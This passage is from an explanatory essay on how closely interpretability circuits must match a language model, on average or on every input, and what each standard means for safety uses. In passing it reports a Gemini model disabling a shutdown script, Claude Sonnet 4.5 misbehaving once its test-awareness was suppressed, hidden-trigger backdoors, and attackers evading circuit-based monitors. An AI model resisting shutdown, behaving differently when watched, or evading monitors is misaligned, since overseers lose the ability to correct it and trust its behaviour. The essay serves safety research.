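Transfer in only one direction suggests that one circuit has a wider domain than the other. In Llama, the circuit found on three-person prompts scored 0.98 on both three-person and two-person prompts. The circuit found on two-person prompts scored 0.90 on two-person prompts but only 0.57 on three-person prompts. A researcher who wants a wide domain should therefore include the harder variants when searching for the circuit.

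These scores are averages, and the test doesn't penalize overshooting. In a task about which object is in which box, a Qwen circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two. The test counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit moved the logit difference almost twice as far as the full model did. The number of pairs whose circuits closely match the model on each other's prompts may be well below 43.

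As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer for each example, cluster examples with similar patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the clusters kept the two variants almost entirely apart. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two of seven when the examples were split at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in advance, and they leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster, which is necessary to know which circuit should explain it.

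A rule based on the text would solve this if the clusters matched visible differences between prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that they sometimes do. Their method uses a single run of the model to trace which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. GPT-2's IOI circuits clustered by the order of the two names. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published IOI circuit scored higher when the giver's name came first. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2 show the same pattern. When each was scored on the name order it was found for, the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 and the recipient-first circuit scored 0.59.

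In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the clusters depended on smaller changes in wording, so a boundary that suits one model may be wrong for another that performs the same task. Franco and colleagues also test whether the traced signals account for where the heads attend, which is different from testing whether the circuit reproduces the model's output on its own. Their clusters suggest where to draw a boundary, but researchers still have to measure the discrepancy on each side of it.

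### Explaining one prompt at a time

The narrowest domain is a single prompt. Matching the model on one prompt is much easier, partly because the researcher can try many circuits and keep the one that fits. Wu and Barez do this openly. For each question, they write nine paraphrases, find one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, and keep whichever of the ten best reproduces the model's answer to the original. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way needed 1.3 per cent of the model's connections to reach a score that otherwise took about half of them.

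Wu and Barez choose the circuit that scores best on the same question it is meant to explain, so adding paraphrases can raise the score but never lower it. If each of ten independent circuits had a 20 per cent chance of matching the answer by luck, at least one would match 89 per cent of the time.

They have some evidence that the best circuits' scores are not due to luck alone. For one IOI prompt, they compared circuits of 500 connections each, including one for the task as a whole, and found 66 connections common to all of them. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 strongly preferred a stereotypical pronoun, they also removed the gender-related features that appeared in the best or the worst of the ten circuits. Removing the best circuit's features reduced the difference in probability between the pronouns by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuit's. This is better evidence than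 the score itself, since the researchers did not select the circuits for this effect. The reduction is small, though, given an initial difference of 0.54.

A correct explanation of one prompt may be of little use for explaining the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. It then measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts that occurred in at least half of the circuits for that task. With one search method, the median share was 88.6 per cent when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

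Many of the heads and MLPs that recurred in a task's circuits did so because they matter for almost everything the model does, so the high figure is less encouraging than it looks. Removing a task's recurring components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's recurring components. The neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their task, but knowing which neurons matter for one prompt hardly helps predict which will matter for another.

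### Choosing the domain to fit

Every circuit is faithful on some domain, because one can always collect the inputs on which its discrepancy is small. An IOI circuit that answers "Mary" to every prompt matches the full model wherever the model is practically certain of "Mary", which is about 1 per cent of prompts if they use 100 names equally often. Apart from the model's rare mistakes, a claim of faithfulness on that domain holds even under a strict tolerance, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the indirect object.

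Less obvious choices raise the same problem. Most of the worst IOI pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found under the original pairing involve a romantic object. A researcher could use this as an excuse to exclude all such prompts and say that the circuit was only ever meant for the others. A few of the worst pairs would remain, but the researcher could keep adding exclusions until the sample contained no failures, whichever circuit they had started with.

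Testing a rule on new inputs shows whether it was fitted to accidents of the original sample. The researcher fixes the rule, draws fresh inputs that satisfy it and counts the failures. If the researcher then changes the rule because of those failures, the new rule needs another fresh sample. This test would not expose the circuit that always answers "Mary", because the rule "prompts whose indirect object is Mary" works as well on new prompts as on old ones. That rule is flawed because it covers very few prompts and the answer to them never varies.

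A learned classifier adds errors. Suppose it correctly classifies 90 per cent of the inputs inside the domain and 90 per cent of those outside. If 40 per cent of all inputs are inside, it correctly accepts 36 per cent of all inputs and wrongly accepts 6 per cent, so one accepted input in seven is outside the domain. If only 10 per cent are inside, it accepts 9 per cent correctly and 9 per cent wrongly, so half of the accepted inputs are outside. Even if the explanation holds on every input in the domain, someone who relies on the classifier knows only that the explanation probably holds on a given accepted input, with a probability that depends on these rates. That probability can also change when inputs come from a new source, because the classifier may make more mistakes on them.

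In the first step of the bucketing method, Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, to separate faults in the explanation from faults in the network. But someone who doesn't know the right answer for an input then can't check whether the claim covers it. The IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested also disagreed with the full model mostly on inputs that the model got wrong. If a network is right 99.7 per cent of the time, the restriction removes few inputs, but they may be the ones on which an explanation is most likely to fail.

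### Describing the domain in advance

Researchers are less able to fit a claim's scope to their results if they describe which inputs it covers before they look for failures. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the conditions under which a conclusion should apply to untested prompts.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives an example of categories fixed in this way. Sun divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each kind, Sun measured how much every connection in Gemma-2-2B matters, then compared the resulting rankings. The 64 kinds formed about five families, such as problems in which both numbers have the same length and problems in which the first is longer. Counting the digits in a new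 problem is enough to identify its kind, so no classifier is needed.

Researchers still have some freedom here, because the number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. Requiring a correlation of 0.6 gave about five families, while requiring 0.4 gave only one. A researcher making a claim about a family would have to fix this threshold in advance too, or test the claim on new problems.

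A domain described in advance may still be small, so a restricted claim should also state the share of inputs it covers and the distribution used to measure that share. A rule that covers 99 per cent of prompts generated from templates may cover a much smaller share of the prompts people write. It also helps to report coverage at several levels of strictness, as Pîslar and colleagues do. In their logic task, single models covered every input when the required IIA was 80 per cent, but about half or less when it was 100 per cent. The result at 80 per cent alone would make the explanation look complete, and the result at 100 per cent alone would not show how much of the remainder was nearly right.

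## Which safety uses need agreement on every input, and what speaks against demanding it?

A circuit that matches its model can serve as evidence about the model's safety. The simplest such argument is that if the circuit never produces a certain forbidden output, and the circuit matches the full model, then the full model never produces that output either. This follows only if the match is close enough on every input, and how close it has to be depends on by how wide a margin the circuit avoids the forbidden output.

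### From a safe circuit to a safe model

A forbidden token's margin is the highest logit of any permitted token minus the forbidden token's logit. Suppose that on every input in the domain, the circuit's margin is at least 2 and the model's margin is within 1.5 of the circuit's. The model's margin is then at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the forbidden token never gets the model's highest logit on that domain.

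The discrepancy in this calculation is the difference between the two margins. Limiting the change in each logit to 1.5 would not be enough, because the margin could then shrink by twice that amount, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, from 2 to −1.

A margin of 0.5 is also safe only if the system always outputs the token with the highest logit. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the forbidden token could appear up to 38 per cent of the time. Keeping its probability below one in a million requires a margin of about 13.8 in the model, and therefore 15.3 in the circuit.

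A limit on the KL divergence can support the argument too, but it may be looser than it seems. If the circuit gives the forbidden token a probability of 0.1 per cent and the divergence is at most 0.1 on every input, the model could still give that token a probability of almost 4 per cent, nearly 40 times as much.

Even a perfect match shows only that the circuit can replace the model. A circuit that contains the whole model has a discrepancy of zero and produces every forbidden output that the model does. Someone still has to show that the circuit is safe on every input. The hope is that this is easier for a small circuit than for the full model.

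Now suppose a researcher knows only that the mean discrepancy is 0.1. The argument can fail only on inputs where the discrepancy is 2 or more. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean *m* is at least *a* on no more than a fraction *m*/*a* of inputs. The model therefore produces the forbidden output on at most 0.1/2, or 5 per cent, of inputs. That could be 50,000 times in a million uses, and the inequality gives no information about any single input. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require a mean discrepancy of 0.000002.

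Longer outputs make the problem worse, because the model generates each token in a new context. If the argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each token, it would fail at least once in 39 per cent of 500-token answers.

### When the inputs change

The 5 per cent limit holds only for the distribution on which the researcher measured the mean. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use, and suppose that no input becomes more than r times as likely. Then

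E_Q[d] = Σ Q(x) · d(x) ≤ Σ r · P(x) · d(x) = r · E_P[d],

so the mean discrepancy grows at most r-fold. This requires a discrepancy that is never negative, because otherwise errors that cancel in testing might not cancel in use.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely prompts, the discrepancy was 5 on one prompt and 0.01 on each of the others. The table shows what happens if someone makes the bad prompt as common as r allows.

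| r | Share of the bad prompt | Mean discrepancy | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 | 15 |

If an adversary always picks the bad prompt, r is 1,000 and the mean equals the maximum. If any input in use had no chance of appearing in testing, r is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

A hidden trigger can produce a very large r without any adversary. For the model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032, Hilton suggests that testers who can't write convincing documents could randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name. Some documents might then convince the model by chance. If three details had to be right and each guess had a 1 per cent chance of being right, only one test document in a million would convince the model, whereas nearly all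 genuine documents in 2032 would. If the discrepancy were 5 on convincing documents and 0 on all others, the mean would be 0.000005 in testing and close to 5 in 2032.

For users who attack a model, r depends on how they search. Someone who draws n random prompts and keeps the worst one can't make any prompt more than n times as likely, because the prompt has to be among the n draws. Ten tries raise the mean discrepancy at most tenfold. But attackers don't have to search at random, and once someone publishes a prompt that works, that prompt can make up any share of later use. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). An average over known jailbreaks can't show that all jailbreaks, including undiscovered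 ones, are blocked.

The same applies to a monitor that watches a circuit for signs of misconduct. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which circuit or features a monitor relies on can write inputs that do not activate them. They also think that sufficiently capable models might learn to spread a computation over many components or hide information where current methods can't find it. If training changes the model in this way, the formula no longer helps, because the discrepancies have changed since they were measured.

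### What each use requires

Many safety uses of interpretability don't involve a claim about every input. Barez and colleagues list what matters most in six of them, such as precision for correcting a model's knowledge and recall (the share of real problems found) for audits. The requirements on a circuit therefore depend on how it will be used.

| Use | Agreement needed between circuit and model |
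|---|---|
| Explaining typical performance | Close on average over the task distribution |
| Editing a behaviour | Close enough to suggest where to edit, followed by tests of the edited model |
| Flagging unusual processing | Close on nearly all ordinary inputs |
| Auditing for rare misconduct | Close on one bad input to explain the misconduct, but on every input to rule it out |
| Giving a guarantee | Closer than the circuit's margin on every input in the domain |

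To explain why a model usually does well, or why it behaved badly in certain cases, we only need evidence about those cases. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). This is good evidence about the cause of the behaviour they saw, and they got it without looking inside the model, but it doesn't show that no prompt could make the model resist.

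Edits can also work without a complete explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the existing tests that Anthropic ran, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. An average was enough because they wanted to know how often the model misbehaves when it is less aware of a test.

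An edit meant to remove a dangerous ability has to meet a stricter test, which applies to the edited model rather than the original circuit. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a team reports removing the circuit for deceptive behaviour, and a backup pathway then takes over. The removed circuit may have matched the original model on every input without being the only way to produce the behaviour. They also note that a model may still reveal supposedly erased knowledge when given particular prompts.

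An operator could flag unusual processing by running the circuit alongside the model and raising an alarm when their outputs differ by more than a threshold. A large discrepancy is useful here because it suggests that the model is relying on something outside the circuit. The circuit has to match the model closely on ordinary inputs to keep false alarms rare. If the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of discrepancies on ordinary inputs, a system that answers a million ordinary queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Catching every bad case would require a different worst-case property, namely a discrepancy above the threshold on every bad input. Misconduct that runs through the circuit would not raise an alarm.

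One input on which a model deceives its user shows that it can deceive, and explaining that case requires a circuit that matches the model on that input. Ruling out deception, however, requires a claim about every input and every part of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though the remaining 70 per cent could contain one. They recommend that auditors report finding no such circuit among the components with, say, the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, which estimate each component's influence, instead of reporting that none exists.

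A reader suggests a way around this problem in a comment on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out the rest and anything hidden in it. The safety argument would then need only its first premise, that the circuit is safe, because nobody would be using the full model. Agreement with the full model would matter only for usefulness, and good average agreement might be enough for that. Another commenter replies that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third points out that a 99.9 per cent explanation might consist of very many small rules that are each sensible but combine unpredictably.

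Of the uses in the table, only a guarantee about the full model needs agreement on every input from the start. Hadad and colleagues call guarantees of faithfulness essential because researchers connect circuit discovery with safety. This holds for claims that a model never does something, but it doesn't follow for the other uses.

### Must an explanation reproduce noise?

Redwood Research chose to compare average losses in causal scrubbing partly because a stricter comparison would require an explanation to reproduce noise. If an explanation had to match the full range of a network's behaviour, researchers would have to explain even a network with random weights, which does "nothing interesting". Similarly, someone who wants to know why a model performs well may have no reason to explain a shortcut that the model uses on some inputs if it makes no difference to average performance.

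The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* discusses interference, which occurs when a network stores several variables in the same unit. Suppose a network should compute x₁² + x₂², but has a single unit that adds the variables and squares the sum. Its output is

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂,

and the last term is the interference. If each variable is 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, the interference is zero on 99 per cent of inputs and +2 or −2 on the rest. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 4, or 0.04.

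A sensible explanation is that the network computes the two squares and makes an unstructured error. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the interference on each input with the interference from another input chosen at random. The errors now occur on different inputs but are just as frequent and as large, so the mean squared error is still 0.04 and the explanation passes. However, the scrubbed and original networks' outputs for the same input differ by 2 on nearly 2 per cent of runs, and occasionally by 4. A worst-case test with a tolerance of 1 would therefore reject the explanation, even though it is correct about everything except which inputs produce the errors.

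This is a good objection to using the worst-case standard for explanations of average performance. It is weaker for safety arguments, which need only a limit on the noise. Suppose an output above 5 would be dangerous. The two squares add up to at most 2, and the interference is at most 2, so the network's output never exceeds 4. This argument doesn't require predicting which inputs cause interference, and the explanation that leaves interference out passes a worst-case test with a tolerance of 2.

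Such limits are harder to use in large networks because, like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, they have to allow for many small errors adding up in the same direction, and an adversary can search for inputs where this happens. Redwood Research's approach also depends on the errors being unstructured. If another part of the network compensates for the interference, replacing the interference at random disrupts that compensation and raises the loss, so a correct explanation has to include the compensation.

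### Failures caused by the ablation

The worst input in a test may reflect the ablation more than the circuit. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that predicts a number, and predicts higher values when an experimenter sets one module to its average activity. This change makes the module look important on data where the network's predictions are already too high, but improves the predictions on data where they are too low. The module may be irrelevant to both sets of data. A search for the largest discrepancy would favour inputs on which such effects are strongest.

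Self-repair adds to the problem. When experimenters disable a component, others may compensate, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Nanda and colleagues cite this as one reason why experiments that change a model's internal activity don't give clean information about the intact model.

These distortions affect averages too. The misleading rankings that Geng and colleagues found in average scores also occur between pairs of circuits found by automated methods. For one group of such pairs, tested with zero ablation, choosing the better-scoring circuit lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Returning to averages would therefore not solve the problem, although an average gives less weight to a single strange input.

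A guarantee can avoid many of the worst cases under resample ablation, because the conclusion concerns the full model, which has no patch input. For any prompt x and any patch input x̃,

model's margin on x ≥ circuit's margin on (x, x̃) − discrepancy on (x, x̃).

The researcher therefore needs only one patch input for which the right-hand side is positive on every prompt, and can ignore patch inputs that put the circuit in a peculiar state. For the docstring circuit, this could mean leaving out the "image" function that appears in most of its worst pairs. Searching over all patch inputs tests the stronger claim that activity outside the circuit doesn't matter. That claim is part of the explanation, but the safety conclusion doesn't depend on it.

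If the researcher uses each prompt as its own patch input, the discrepancy is always zero, but the circuit is then just the full model, and showing that it is safe is no easier than before. Fixing one patch input for all prompts, or one for each template, prevents this.

### Circuits that grow with the standard

Strict agreement may also require a circuit so large that it explains little. For example, some of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified included most of the network.

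The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met a similar difficulty in very small networks. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger network, 5 of the 16 neurons formed a neat group that tracks the largest numbers seen so far. Most of the other 11 had dense connections, and the errors from approximating each neuron became more significant as the analysis went on. An explanation that covered only the group of 5 would be short, but there is no reason to expect it to match the network on every list.

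Some evidence points the other way. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, reports circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as IOI, whose circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. The smaller circuits also work when mean ablation uses averages over the entire training data rather than just the task's prompts. But Gao and his colleagues trained new models designed to have sparse connections, and he only guesses that the method could extend to existing models. The test also still averages over prompts.

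Researchers can reduce the need for larger circuits by choosing a discrepancy measure that ignores harmless differences. GPT-2 small favours round years more than the greater-than circuit does, although both choose correct years. A KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises this difference, but one that compares only the total probability of correct and incorrect years does not. If the model gives correct years a total probability of 99 per cent and the circuit gives them 98 per cent, the second divergence is only 0.003, however each spreads that probability over individual years.

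For a forbidden output, only errors in one direction matter. If the circuit's margin is 2 and the model's is 10, the gap of 8 exceeds a tolerance of 1.5, but the model is safer than the circuit. Counting a gap only when the model's margin is smaller preserves the safety argument and may allow the circuit to leave out components that only make the model safer. However, the researcher then has to decide in advance which differences are harmless. A certificate that ignores differences between permitted outputs offers no protection if one of those outputs later turns out to be dangerous.

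### Should interpretability aim at guarantees?

It may seem unfair to demand guarantees of circuits when other safety methods don't offer them. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a related complaint in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He used to think that only interpretability could make detection reliable, because a deceptive AI could fake good behaviour but not its internal processes. He now calls this view an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet.

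Neel Nanda doubts that any current approach will make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, by which he tentatively means a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called for a "portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. He also said, more bluntly, that he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive.

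A portfolio of monitors can be much better than any one of them, but the benefit depends on who chooses the inputs. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past both, and searching for inputs that fool both would raise that chance. Such a defence may be the best available, and an average miss rate is a fair description of it if the number of attempts an attacker gets is also reported.

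In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose tasks on which they can measure progress, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and start with the simplest methods. They no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than testing it from outside. One reason was that they couldn't tell how much approximation error was acceptable, or what it meant to reduce the error slightly without eliminating it. For a forbidden output, the margin determines how much error is acceptable, but for most of the behaviours they study nobody has defined an output to forbid.

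Gao replied that full understanding is still worth pursuing, partly because it is more likely to carry over to future models. He concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, and proposes starting with weaker measures and tightening them over time. His example for circuits is to apply causal scrubbing without making the model perform worse, which still tests average performance. A commenter objects that a fully reliable answer to even one question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Guaranteeing that a circuit agrees with the model on every input poses the same difficulty.

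ARC also has high ambitions, but it defines an explanation as an estimate of a model's average loss, derived from the model's structure and not from samples. A detailed enough explanation of the average can also locate the inputs where the model fails. For example, one AlgZoo network with 10 parameters has the task of identifying the smaller of two numbers. ARC worked out from its weights that it can err only when the numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC has not managed this for the network with 432 parameters.

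Hadad and colleagues aim for the stronger standard, and Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) state worst-case guarantees as their goal in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They regard interpretability as one layer of defence, not a "standalone guarantee of safety", and would generally let developers deploy systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. They also recommend combining mechanistic analysis with formal verification whenever possible.

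Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same practical direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Neither kind of work needs a circuit that matches the model on every input. But if operators can rely less on written reasoning to catch misconduct, they need to know how often an internal monitor misses the rare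 cases, which an average over ordinary inputs doesn't measure.
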